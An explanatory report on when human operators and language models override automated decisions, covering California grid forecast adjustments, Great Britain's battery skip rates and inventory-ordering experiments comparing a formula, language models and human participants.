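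The monitor thinks the product covers too short a period. Suppose an operator at five o'clock is worried about seven o'clock. A gas plant that takes 90 minutes to start needs its order by half past five. The product only checks whether there is enough capacity for the next 15 minutes or so, which charged batteries can easily provide, but some of them may be empty by seven. The monitor therefore wants a product that covers the next one to four hours, and argues that this is probably the only workable way to reduce the large evening adjustments.

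A pilot program casts some doubt on that argument. In December 2025 CAISO began working on the causes of its real-time adjustments. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (April 2026) reports that average adjustments in peak hours fell from 1,400 MW in January and February 2025 to 50 MW a year later, with no new product. Flows between areas also matched more closely between the 15-minute and 5-minute markets, and in most periods plants had more room to raise their output than a year before.

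If operators could give up nearly all of the adjustment, much of it was probably habit or compensation for faults that CAISO could fix. But the comparison is between two winters rather than randomly chosen days, and California added many batteries between them. The pilot also ended in early March, so it did not test a summer evening with every plant running.

In May 2026 CAISO added a new product, imbalance reserves, to the day-ahead market. It pays for capacity to cover the difference between the day-ahead forecast and what happens on the day. Operators used to cover that difference by raising the demand forecast in the follow-up step. They now raise it much less, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) and a memo by Hildebrandt (2026), the head of the market monitor, in *Department of Market Monitoring report*. The table includes the winter pilot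 for comparison.

| Manual adjustment to the forecast | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real time, peak hours, January and February | 1,400 MW | 50 MW |
| Day ahead, average over July | 835 MW | 125 MW |
| Day ahead, hours affected in July | 452 | 139 |

The reserves cost about $10.6 million from May to July across California and two areas that the power company PacifiCorp runs in neighboring states. The market now prices this protection separately from the forecast, much as Fildes and Goodwin advised for stock reserves.

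The amount to buy is still in dispute. A statistical model estimates how far demand, minus wind and solar output, might differ from the forecast. CAISO first planned to buy enough to cover 97.5% of cases. But in 2025, when operators made these adjustments by hand, they aimed that high on only 4% of days and made no adjustment on 52%. The monitor argued that the planned level would be too high in many hours, and CAISO settled on covering 90% of cases.

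2025 was a quiet year, so the operators' restraint does not prove that a smaller reserve is safe. But the monitor also points to factors that operators consider and the model leaves out, including fire danger, the availability of imports and the possible loss of a plant. Operators can also wait and start more plants on the day if the forecast worsens. The model in effect assumes that CAISO must buy all its protection the day before, so the reserve it calculates tends to be too large.

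A smaller fix removed a manual task. Sometimes one plant's data were contradictory, so no schedule could satisfy every constraint and the market run failed. Operators dealt with this by leaving the plant out. Since November 13, 2025, the software has relaxed the constraint that can't be met just enough to get a solution, and scheduled the plant with the others. A plant may occasionally be unable to follow its schedule, but CAISO reports very few failed runs since the change.

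### What operators still do by hand

Operators still have to handle voltage support, plant tests and bad data. CAISO has also kept the option of adjusting the day-ahead forecast for operational concerns that, according to its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (July 2026), the market may not capture. Operators did not use this option in May 2026, but used it for 19 hours in June and 139 hours in July, when a heat wave and wildfires strained the western grid. The new reserves had replaced most of the routine adjustments, but operators still added their own margin when conditions became difficult.

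Operators also have to take over when the software produces no result. At a CAISO market call on August 6, 2026, a participant asked about exceptional dispatches that operators had issued because some market runs were missing, according to the minutes (CAISO 2026).

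## Control engineers who pass over batteries in Great Britain

Since 2023, battery owners in Great Britain have argued with the grid operator about whether its control engineers ignore cheap batteries and call on expensive gas plants instead. The engineers work mainly through the Balancing Mechanism, a market where power stations and batteries state prices for changing their output at short notice. An offer is a price for producing more, and a bid is a price for producing less or, for a battery, charging.

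### What counts as a skip

If engineers buy 5 megawatt-hours from a gas plant at £120 each when a battery has offered 2 megawatt-hours at £90 each, they have skipped the battery under the definition in NESO's *Skip rates*. The skip rate is 40%, and the skip cost £60.

NESO draws up its cheapest-first list after the event, and the software may not have recommended those choices to the engineers at the time, so a skip is not always an override. According to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*, the control room sorts units into zones such as North, South, Wind and Battery to keep the workload manageable and to suit the older dispatch algorithm. If the software recommends the cheapest plant in the South zone while a cheaper battery is available in the Battery zone, an engineer who follows the recommendation skips the battery, while one who calls the battery instead avoids the skip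 but overrides the software.

### The complaint and the new software

In July 2023 the Electricity Storage Network, a trade body with 80 members, sent an open letter to National Grid, which ran the electricity system at the time. The trade body complained that the control room had skipped large batteries 80% of the time between November 2022 and May 2023, costing consumers about £150 million, and blamed outdated computer systems and manual processes. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reports that the market analysts Modo Energy put the rate for 2023 alone at 91%.

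Engineers might skip batteries because they send instructions manually, even if they have nothing against batteries. An engineer who needs 300 MW quickly could send one instruction to a large gas plant or one to each of six 50 MW batteries. The engineer may accept a higher price to save time, much as the Alibaba packer reaches for a larger box.

In December 2023 the operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform, whose bulk dispatch algorithm chooses among batteries and other small units and sends hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the energy that the control room called from batteries rose by 425% and the number of instructions by 1,347%. The average instruction shrank to little more than a third of its former size, and sending so many small instructions by hand would have been hard. New batteries also joined the grid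 in those months, so the platform does not account for all of the growth.

By Modo Energy's measure, the battery skip rate fell from 90% in December 2023 to 76% in August 2024. But for instructions that engineers flagged as dealing with network problems, which they still issued by hand, it fell only from 97% to 91% (Modo Energy, *Skip rates*, 2024). In September 2024, a group of battery developers complained to the government that the operator consistently underused batteries for such problems (Green, *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints*, 2024).

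### How the rate falls with each exclusion

The two sides disagreed about what counted as a skip. NESO, which took over the system in October 2024, commissioned the consultancy LCP Delta to develop a measure of skips and began publishing data on the measure that December. The table shows how much energy remains after each stage of exclusions. The volumes come from NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) and appear to cover 2025. The last column divides skipped energy by accepted energy.

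| Stage: what it removes | Accepted (TWh) | Skipped (TWh) | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing | 22.6 | 14.5 | 64% |
| 1: wind farms' offers to produce more | 22.6 | 12.2 | 54% |
| 2: units behind a network limit or with very long notice | 12.3 | 6.6 | 54% |
| 3: actions that engineers flagged as managing the network | 8.9 | 4.3 | 48% |
| 4: reversals of earlier instructions | 8.9 | 4.2 | 47% |
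| 5: other units that need more than about half an hour's notice | 5.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 6: units used for mandatory frequency response | 3.8 | 1.4 | 37% |

Skipped energy falls by about nine tenths. The rate falls much less, because most stages also remove energy from the accepted total.

Stage 1 removes skips that were never real, since a wind farm cannot produce more than the wind allows. Stages 2 and 3 remove more than half of all the skipped energy, but this does not show that the engineers relieved overloaded lines as cheaply as they could. NESO takes its headline rate from stage 5, which covers only about a fifth of the energy that the control room accepts.

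Stage 6 adds frequency response, which the original benchmark omitted. The grid's frequency has to stay close to 50 hertz, and some plants help by changing their output automatically when it drifts. A plant can increase its output only if it has spare capacity. Engineers may therefore pay a gas plant to run below full power, then leave its cheap spare capacity unused so that it can still respond. Both decisions count against the engineers when judged by price alone.

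In a worked example from NESO, engineers accept 5 megawatt-hours and skip 2 cheaper ones, a skip rate of 40%. One skipped unit is providing frequency response, and the engineers have accepted one of the expensive units to position it to do the same. Excluding those two units leaves 1 megawatt-hour skipped for 4 accepted, or 25%.

### The rate since January 2025

The stage 5 skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, credits many small improvements. NESO updated the platform, assigned an engineer to battery dispatch around the clock, and gave the control room a tool that shows which units to call next to avoid skips. Like Zara with its pricing screen, NESO made these changes without a randomized comparison, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

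*Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) set an average skip rate target of 30% for January to June 2026. The rate stayed between 29% and 31% from January to May, about ten points below the same months of 2025, but rose to 35% in June. The six-month average was 31%, narrowly missing the target. In July the rate reached 39%, only 2.4 points lower than a year earlier, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

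ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the average skip rate for batteries alone fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. In July 2026 it was about 44%, the same as in July 2025, because the amounts of battery energy accepted and skipped had grown in similar proportion. Engineers accepted about 208 gigawatt-hours of the battery energy that was among the cheapest choices, up from 77 a year earlier, and skipped 166, up from 61.

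NESO suggests that in June and July engineers committed slow plants early and held batteries back for later, then found that conditions had changed. It also cites periods of low or negative prices. The price explanation looks weak, because Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports only 28 hours of negative day-ahead prices from June to August, compared with 54 in the previous summer.

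A change of method probably did not cause the summer rise either. NESO has renamed the measure the "Energy Balancing skip rate", and in 2025 it twice reissued its figures to correct errors. It planned four more changes for summer 2026, including new data on storage and the exclusion of units with certain reserve contracts. But in the July report NESO still used stage 5 and said the storage update was yet to come. After these changes, a lower rate will not by itself show that the engineers are choosing better.

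### Twenty-five possible causes

NESO ran a root-cause analysis of skips with help from the consultancy Baringa Partners. Staff workshops and a first look at the data produced a list of possible causes, and the analysts then tested 25 hypotheses. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* gives the results as of April 2026.

They first checked whether each suspected cause rose and fell with skips. They also used Granger tests, which show whether earlier values of one series help to predict another, and machine-learning models that predict skips from many variables at once. Finally, they tried to separate causes from coincidences with causal models, comparing more than 8,000 combinations.

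The analysts called a cause strong if it changed the skip rate by more than 2 percentage points, affected more than 5% of the skipped or wrongly accepted energy, or had a correlation above 0.7. The thresholds for weak were 0.5 points, 1% and 0.3, and the analysts used judgment where the measures disagreed. A "strong" cause may therefore account for only a modest share of skips. The main ratings were:

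| Rating | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Strong | Mandatory frequency response; quick, slow and balancing reserve contracts; allocation of energy between zones |
| Moderate | Spinning pumped-storage units; wind forecast errors; the Open Balancing Platform; the older software's advice; lost connections with plants; capacity held back before the evening peak; energy to replace wind power that engineers had turned down |
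| Weak | Individual engineers' decisions; difficult system conditions; how fast plants can change output; the safety margin on network limits; demand forecast errors; swings in frequency |

Some ratings changed during the study. In January 2026 the analysts rated actions to create spare capacity as a moderate cause, but by April more detailed modeling suggested that the connection was a coincidence. They first rated energy to replace wind power as a weak cause, with a note to "reject and move on", but later raised it to moderate.

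### How much depended on the engineers

Two of the three strong causes are duties that the price list does not include. Suppose NESO has already paid a battery to stand ready in case a power station fails. The battery's offer is cheap, but an engineer who uses it may have no reserve left if one does. Holding the battery back is then counted as a skip. Frequency response is a similar duty, and excluding it cut the skipped energy remaining at stage 5 by about 30%.

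Much of the engineers' apparent preference for gas plants was therefore an error in the benchmark. As with the supermarket managers who ordered early, the calculation was incomplete, and scoring people against it would have penalized them for doing their jobs.

Skips caused by allocating energy between zones are harder to justify. When engineers take an expensive unit in one zone and leave a cheaper one in another, the grid does not necessarily require it. NESO lists this cause under operational discretion, although the zones exist to divide up the work and suit an old algorithm. Better software could remove many of these skips without losing what the engineers know.

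The analysts found only a minor relationship between skips and individual engineers, and warned that this result had clear limitations. Total experience made little difference. The relationship was moderate for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, but this may be partly chance, since two difficult evenings can make an engineer with only five recorded shifts seem to skip batteries unusually often.

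The weak rating is also poor evidence about the effect of habits that all the engineers share. If every engineer holds back 200 MW of batteries before the evening peak, their skip rates will be similar no matter how many skips this causes. The study rated holding back capacity as a moderate cause of skips, with a clear relationship for some units.

The relationships NESO found tended to be "non-linear, intermittent or contradictory", and an analysis of how several causes combine was inconclusive. The study covered only the skips that remain at stages 5 and 6, so it did not examine most of the decisions engineers make to manage the network.

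### Skips that save money

NESO judges every five-minute period separately, so some of the choices it counts as skips reduce the total cost. Suppose a gas plant offers extra output for £60 per megawatt-hour between 18:00 and 18:30 but charges £100 before and after. It needs time to raise and lower its output, so the engineers also have to buy 10 megawatt-hours at £100 to get 50 at £60. They pay £4,000 in all, while a battery at £80 would cost £4,800 for the same 60 megawatt-hours. Although the gas plant is cheaper overall, the battery counts as skipped during the periods at £100.

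NESO decided not to correct the measure for this, because the calculation would be complicated and would affect few units. It estimates that the skip rate cannot fall below about 21%, though it calls the estimate indicative and based on limited data. If that is right, at most about ten percentage points of the 31% average in the first half of 2026 were avoidable.

NESO estimates that the skips left at stage 6 cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5% of what it spent on energy balancing in this market. LCP Delta checked the calculation and agreed that the figure is probably too high. The calculation assumes that a battery could have discharged at both five and six o'clock, though discharging at five may have left it empty by six. Limiting each battery to one full cycle a day lowers the estimate by about 25%.

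The trade body's £150 million for seven months is about £21 million a month. That figure covers an earlier period and probably includes many skips that NESO now excludes from its measure, so the difference does not tell us how much the engineers have improved.

### The battery owners' reply

Battery owners accept that some skips have good reasons, but they think many of the rest are avoidable. At NESO's forum in January 2026, a participant objected that the control room was holding batteries back in case it needed them later. The participant argued that NESO already buys reserve for that purpose and should buy more if it needs more. The objection is strong because a battery that waits without a contract earns nothing for the service. NESO replied that it does not class this as an acceptable reason and still counts such skips in its measure.

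Modo Energy thinks the problem is getting worse. Batteries offered NESO more than twice as much energy in summer 2026 as in summer 2025, but NESO took almost the same amount in both. According to Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* (2026), in August NESO took 5% of the battery offers that were cheap enough to be chosen, down from 12% a year earlier, even though they were £35 per megawatt-hour cheaper than gas.

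These figures seem to contradict NESO's, which show engineers accepting more than half of such offers in July. The gap is so large that Modo must be counting many actions that NESO's stages remove. The two also differ on growth, partly because Modo covers only offers. In NESO's July figures, about 70% of the battery energy that engineers accepted at a competitive price came from bids, in which batteries charge. The control room may have become much better at charging batteries but not have used them more to replace gas.

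### Batteries behind a full line

The most awkward skips involve batteries and pumped-storage plants on the wrong side of an overloaded line. On a windy day, Scotland may produce more power than the lines to England can carry, so engineers pay some units there to produce less and buy replacement power farther south.

Suppose the operator of a Scottish battery has sold 50 megawatt-hours for the coming hour at £100 each. The engineers tell the operator not to discharge, so the operator buys the energy back from NESO at £80 per megawatt-hour, keeping £1,000 and a full charge. NESO pays £6,000 for replacement power at £120 per megawatt-hour, for a net cost of £2,000. A gas plant reducing its output instead would have paid back only £70 per megawatt-hour, the amount it saves on fuel. NESO's net cost would then have been £2,500, so the battery looks £500 cheaper.

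But the battery can sell the same energy again for the next hour, a practice known as repetitive re-trading (Critchley 2026, *UK*). If the line stays full for four hours and the engineers turn the battery down each time, NESO pays £8,000. If they turn down the gas plant in the first hour, the battery empties itself and the problem does not return, so NESO pays £2,500 in total. An engineer who anticipates re-trading will skip the battery and save £5,500.

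In *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026) estimate that re-trading added between £58 million and £98 million to balancing costs in 2025, well above the roughly £35 million a year that NESO's measured skips cost. They call re-trading a rational response to the incentives, but say the control room's decisions about it are inconsistent. The engineers' knowledge is useful, but this inconsistency means battery owners cannot predict how they will apply it.

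NESO considered showing engineers a price list that includes the expected cost of re-trading, but its current technology cannot predict in real time what storage owners will do. NESO is instead considering a fixed rule that engineers turn down power stations before storage when a line is full. Anyone could check such a rule, but it would also apply on days when a battery had no chance to sell its energy twice.

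Storage owners object for other reasons. Modo Energy argues in *Constraints retrading* (2026) that the rule would leave storage idle and unable to charge from surplus wind power through the Balancing Mechanism, costing consumers millions. It also attributes 78% of the re-trading problem to pumped-storage plants, not batteries. In Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026), the Electricity Storage Network warns that developing several reforms in isolation could undermine investors' confidence. NESO's consultation on the shortlisted options closed on November 26, 2026.

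### Optimizing within the network's limits

NESO is also trying to put more of what engineers and battery owners know into the software. Control engineers used to know little about how long a battery could keep going, so NESO limited battery instructions to 15 minutes, and later to 30. Under a change to the grid's technical rules, storage owners had until November 5, 2026 to start reporting how much energy each unit could deliver or absorb, minute by minute. If a battery holds 50 megawatt-hours and has promised 20 MW of reserve for half an hour in the evening, its owner can report 40 megawatt-hours as available around that time and hold back the other 10.

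The Open Balancing Platform is also due to optimize across the whole country, which should reduce the skips caused by dividing units into zones. Another planned feature, optimization within a constraint, addresses the developers' complaint about overloaded lines. According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, engineers will set the limit on a line, and the software will choose among the units behind it using their prices and technical data over time. In late 2024 NESO scheduled this feature for summer 2025, but a later roadmap moved it to 2026.

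To judge these decisions, NESO has developed a separate skip rate for units behind overloaded lines. It divides the grid into areas with no active limit inside them and compares the engineers' choices with the cheapest available in each area. The method assumes that the engineers corrected the flow by the right amount and that all units in an area relieve the line equally well. It therefore still counts a skip when an engineer reduces the output of a more expensive unit because that unit has more effect on the line.

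## Language models and people overriding an inventory formula

NESO is adding its engineers' knowledge to its software one feature at a time. A language model, a program trained on text, might be a shortcut. It can read a product description, a date or a colleague's note and change a recommendation, even if nobody has written a rule for that situation. If this works well enough, the model could override the formula instead of a person.

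*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ordering formula, language models that could override it, and people who could override both.

### The ordering formula

The task is to decide each week how many units of one product to order. The shop earns a fixed profit on each sale and pays a holding cost for each unit left at the end of the week. Customers who find an empty shelf do not come back for the item later.

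The formula uses the average *d* and the standard deviation *s* of weekly demand so far. If the supplier promises delivery in *L* weeks, the stock target is

(1 + *L*)*d* + *z*√(1 + *L*)*s*

The first term covers expected demand up to and including the week when the order arrives, and the second is safety stock. As in the newsvendor calculation, *z* is zero if the profit on a sale equals the weekly holding cost, and 0.84 if the profit is four times that cost. The order quantity is the target minus the units on the shelf and already on order, up to a cap of *d* + 1.645*s*.

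Suppose demand averages 230 units a week with a standard deviation of 50, delivery takes two weeks, and profit equals holding cost. The target is 3 × 230 = 690 units. A shop with 390 units on the shelf or on order therefore orders 300, just under the cap of 312.

The formula assumes that average demand stays the same, that suppliers deliver on time and that every order arrives. It does not use the date or the product description.

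### How much the language models added

Baek and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,320 simulated ordering problems, each about 50 weeks long. Of these, 720 use randomly generated demand, and the other 600 use 2019 sales of 200 products from the fashion chain H&M, with each product's description and the calendar dates. Orders arrive immediately in a third of the problems and after four weeks in another third. In the rest, they take one to three weeks or never arrive.

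The score is the shop's profit divided by what it would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over, with losses counted as zero. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SabreAgent* that even a shop with perfect foresight would average 0.87, because it starts empty and has nothing to sell until its first delivery.

The table shows the scores for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three language models tested. The first three columns are averages of results that Liu and colleagues recomputed from the published data.

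| Method | Immediate delivery | Four-week delivery | Erratic delivery, with lost orders | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.494 |
| Model forecasts, formula calculates the order | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.501 |
| Model sees the formula's order and decides | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.538 |

When deliveries were reliable, results were best when the language model forecast demand and the formula calculated the order. The model alone did badly when deliveries took four weeks and it had to track several orders at once. When orders could disappear, the model did much better if it made the final decision, because the formula kept counting units that would never arrive.

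The model had instructions to override the formula for late deliveries, lasting changes in demand, seasons and lost shipments. These are largely the difficulties built into the benchmark, so the model did not have to discover the formula's weaknesses. A planner's hardest problem may be one that nobody anticipated.

The type of demand also mattered. These scores leave out the problems with erratic delivery:

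| Demand | Formula alone | Model alone | Model forecasts, formula calculates | Model sees the formula's order and decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Sudden drop | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Rising trend | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Falling trend | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Artificial repeating cycle | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Real H&M products | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

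The formula was best on steady demand and on artificial cycles, which come without a product description. With real products, the language model could use what it had learned about clothes. For a swimwear item, it wrote in March that the high season was beginning, and in November that the item was deep in its off-season.

When average demand was steady, the model made the same mistake as demand planners who react to random movements in sales. In one problem with an average of 100 units a week, demand reached 145 by chance in the ninth week. The model recorded a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Demand over the next five weeks was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

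The model also responded weakly to costs. Working alone, it had stock left over in 74% of weeks when profit equaled holding cost and in 76% when profit was 19 times holding cost. The formula's share of such weeks rose from 47% to 60%.

Grok 4.1 Fast had a similar pattern of scores. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.46 both with and without the formula's advice. All three were fast, low-cost models, and a stronger one might overreact less.

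### A shipment that never arrives

In one problem with erratic delivery, involving an H&M strap top, the formula recommended ordering nothing in week 10 because it counted 936 units as on their way. Gemini reduced that count to 390 because the orders from weeks 1, 3 and 4 had never arrived, and it ordered 210 units.

Baek and colleagues describe only that week, but the formula can show what might happen next. The example below uses the earlier target of 690 and assumes that customers want 230 units every week, that the 390 real units are already on the shelf, and that all new orders arrive after two weeks. The person uses the same formula but writes off the 546 missing units.

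| Week | Formula counts | Formula orders | Shop sells | Person counts | Person orders | Shop sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 936 | 0 | 230 | 390 | 300 | 230 |
| 11 | 706 | 0 | 160 | 460 | 230 | 160 |
| 12 | 546 | 144 | 0 | 530 | 160 | 230 |
| 13 | 690 | 0 | 0 | 460 | 230 | 230 |
| 14 | 690 | 0 | 144 | 460 | 230 | 230 |
| 15 | 546 | 144 | 0 | 460 | 230 | 230 |

Over the six weeks, the shop sells 534 units with the formula and 1,310 with the person. Sales under the formula do not recover, because the missing units stay in its count forever. They fill all but 144 units of the target, so the shop sells 144 units every third week, about a fifth of demand. If the missing units reached 690, the formula would stop ordering.

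Writing off a shipment can also be a mistake. If the 546 units were only late, the person would end up with more than two weeks of extra stock. In the benchmark, an order that has not arrived after three weeks never will, so the model was right to write off the older orders. A real planner could phone the supplier to find out whether a late order was still coming.

### Sixty-nine people and three products

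Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a computer game based on the same task. Each participant managed up to three H&M products: a swimwear item with immediate delivery, a blazer that took one week to arrive, and trousers whose orders never arrived a quarter of the time. They worked in a different way with each product, in random order, and completed 187 games. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses.

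| Who placed the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's order | 0.466 |
| Model that saw the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Same model, with a person's written guidance every four weeks | 0.464 |
| Person who saw both orders and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

The people who saw both orders did best, and their lead over the model and over people who saw only the formula is very unlikely to be due to chance. Written guidance did not help the model, which scored slightly higher without it.

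People working with a model can score higher on average than either the people or the model alone, even if nobody does better than they could by working alone or copying the model. Suppose the model scores 0.5, half of the people would score 0.4 alone and half would score 0.6. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the model alone and 0.5 for the people alone.

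Baek and colleagues define complementarity in two ways. The group measure is the average score of people working with the model, minus either the average score of people working alone or the model's own score, whichever is higher. It came to 0.050, a gain of about 10%. The individual measure makes the same comparison for one person. The researchers could not calculate it directly because nobody played the same product both with and without the model.

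The researchers could still estimate the smallest share of people who must have benefited. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less by taking the better of their own result and the model's, but only 40% do so when they work with the model. Then 60% score above 0.5 with the model and only 20% would have done so anyway, so at least 40% must have benefited. The researchers calculate this gap at every possible score and take the largest. The estimated minimum share was 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers.

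These estimates are probably too high. Each combination of product and way of working had only about 20 people, and the largest gap between two such small groups will usually be above zero even if nobody gained. The comparison also uses the model's average over 100 runs, whereas each participant saw a single run, so someone who accepted every order in a lucky run would count as having benefited. The average individual gain was clearly positive only for the swimwear, and it was slightly negative for the blazer.

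### When people changed the model's order

Participants who saw both orders often changed the model's order just after a jump in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. They also ordered more trousers than the model in the later weeks, because the model sometimes missed lost shipments and followed the formula. Other participants gave written guidance on the same subjects, and one told the model to "ignore the in-transit inventory".

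The model also overrides the formula for these reasons. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and models use the same kind of reasoning but make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's errors. If the model and the person each miss 30% of lost shipments, together they miss only 9% if their mistakes are independent, but still 30% if they always miss the same ones.

Participants therefore gave a second opinion on information the model already had, such as the description, the date and the stock records. They had no private information of the kind merchants or schedulers may have, such as news that a supplier is in trouble. The experiment shows the value of a careful check, but it doesn't test the value of that private information. The researchers also didn't test whether a second language model could have done the checking.

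### A better formula

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com improved the formula instead. Their system scored 0.631 on the same 1,320 problems, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method, and used no language model when placing orders. The new formula alone scored 0.618.

The new formula combines several simple forecasts and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It also corrects an error in the standard stock target. Suppose the shelf is empty this week, customers want 50 units, and 100 units arrive next week. Those customers leave without buying, so they use up none of the delivery. The standard target still subtracts their demand from it, which makes the order too large. When orders can disappear, the new formula estimates how many will arrive and simulates several ordering rules before choosing an order.

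Most of the remaining gain came from a language model that the team used before the simulated year began. The model used each H&M product's description to draw a curve of how sales should vary over 52 weeks, and the forecaster gave the curve more or less weight as real sales came in. On the real products, this raised the score by about 0.018. Preparing the curves took 674 requests to the model, compared with 64,200 if the team had asked it about every order.

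The team also let the model adjust the finished system's orders each week in a sample of 124 problems. This clearly lowered the score for real products with four-week deliveries and slightly raised it for real products with erratic deliveries. It made no clear difference on the other problems.

Much of the benefit of overriding the original formula therefore came from its weakness, as when demand planners correct badly tuned software. But the new formula's score somewhat overstates its performance, because the team chose part of the formula after seeing how an earlier version did on the test problems. The new formula also identifies lost orders from changes in the total number of units on order. This works only if lost orders never enter that total, but Baek and colleagues describe them as staying in it, so the new formula may have used information that the original participants did not have.

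*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) and *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) also used language models to write ordering rules in advance. One problem in the first paper specifies average demand, the delivery time and every cost. It is a good test of mathematical skill, but a planner would have no information that the model lacks.

### Stored know-how at JD.com

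JD.com also uses language models in its daily planning. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that a planner might ask for the computer department's November sales plan. The assistant looks up the department's stored procedure, turns it into a list of tasks, writes the database queries and analysis code for each task, and revises the list as results come in. In the published example, it proposes a sales target of about 120 million yuan and a much larger budget for holiday promotions.

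Qi and colleagues report that planners spent about 40% less time on weekly data analysis. The share of plans that were off by less than 5% rose by 22%, and the rate at which stock was available to fill orders rose by 2% to 3%. The researchers describe no comparison group, so better forecasts or a calmer market could explain some of the improvement. The stored procedure in the example is also very general. Its steps are to study past sales and website traffic, identify what drives sales and then write the plan. These steps would help a new employee, but they include nothing about a particular supplier.

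*SPORD* describes JD.com's other system, NetSim, which simulates possible delivery routes and stock assignments. An optimizer chooses among them without a language model. Experts first rule out impractical routes and set policies for restocking and delivery times. NetSim stores these settings by type of problem, such as fresh food or electronics, and the next project starts from them.

Since NetSim's introduction in 2025, the share of orders shipped from another region has fallen from 6.1% to 4.9%. JD.com reports that better assignment of products to warehouses saves more than $73 million a year. These figures cover the whole platform, and the team did not compare planning with and without the stored settings. The claim that these settings turn individual experience into a lasting company asset therefore describes the design's purpose, not a measured result. The settings record what an expert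 chose but not necessarily why, so outdated ones may be hard to spot.

A test of the simulator's accuracy shows how much JD.com's stock depends on people. Using only the standard restocking rules and the goods already on their way, the simulator produced 78% of the warehouses' actual stock. When the team added the orders that staff had placed by hand, the figure rose to 108%, and a combined measure of accuracy for stock and sales rose from 77.7% to 94.2%. The simulator copied those orders from the records rather than predicting them, and the test does not show why staff placed them or whether they were good decisions.

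### General and site-specific knowledge

A language model can learn general knowledge from ordinary text, such as that blazers sell better in autumn than in July almost everywhere. It can use site-specific knowledge, such as the worn pump on machine A or an office party near a particular shop, only if a person or system has recorded it.

Records of what experts do can sometimes replace a written explanation of how they do it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a language model 320 exchanges in which a child made a math mistake, with replies from a novice tutor and an expert. The model wrote a guide to how the experts respond. People who had never tutored math then wrote replies using either this guide or one based on interviews with expert tutors.

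A language model scored the replies from 0 to 10. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview-based guide and disappeared with the model's guide. Most of the advantage of the model's guide over the interview-based one came from a more caring tone, which may matter less in a warehouse.

The tutors' replies also depended mainly on the conversation, which the model could read in full, but an order log rarely includes what the planner knew. If a manager orders 200 extra bottles of water because of a street festival, the log records only the 200 bottles, and a model that learns from it might repeat the order next year.

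The manager could instead type a note about the festival. That would take a minute, far less time than adding a constraint to an optimizer, so language models might make it worthwhile to record temporary facts. Written guidance did not help the model in the classroom experiment, but Baek and colleagues think more frequent or better-structured guidance might.

Experienced planners might do better or worse than the participants. They may know things about their products that the students could not see on the screen. But they handle far more items, and a category manager with 39,000 products cannot study the model's reasoning for each one every week. Participants in the game also saw how many units customers had wanted, even when the shelf was empty. Real shops usually lack that figure, which led the supermarket employees to cut orders after a stockout.

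## Accepting, filtering or forbidding overrides

In the classroom game, the people who saw both recommendations could place any order they liked. A company has to decide how much of that freedom to give its planners. It can accept every override, accept only those that pass some test, ask planners what they know and leave the calculation to the software, or forbid overrides altogether.

### What a request to override reveals

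A company should accept an override if it expects to gain from it, given everything it knows about the case, including that this particular person wants to make this particular change.

In the workshop with the worn pump, moving four hours of work off machine A saves €200 if the machine would have overheated and costs €80 if it would not. Suppose the manager cannot inspect the pump but knows that A would overheat on 10 days in 100. Moving the work every day would lose an average of €52 a day. But the day-shift scheduler, who can hear the pump, asks to move the work on 9 of the 10 days when A would overheat and, out of caution, on 9 of the other 90. When the scheduler asks, the chance that A would overheat is 9 in 18, or 50%. The average gain from moving the work is then 0.5 × €200 − 0.5 × €80 = €60, so the manager should agree.

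The night-shift scheduler also catches 9 of the 10 bad days but requests an override on 36 of the good days. When this scheduler requests an override, the chance of overheating is only 20%, below the break-even point of 29%, so accepting the request loses €24 on average. The manager should refuse it, even though it looks the same in the log as the other scheduler's request.

A quick check can be better than accepting or refusing a request outright. If a mechanic can test the pump for €10, the manager gains an average of 0.5 × €200 − €10 = €90 from a day-shift request and €30 from a night-shift one.

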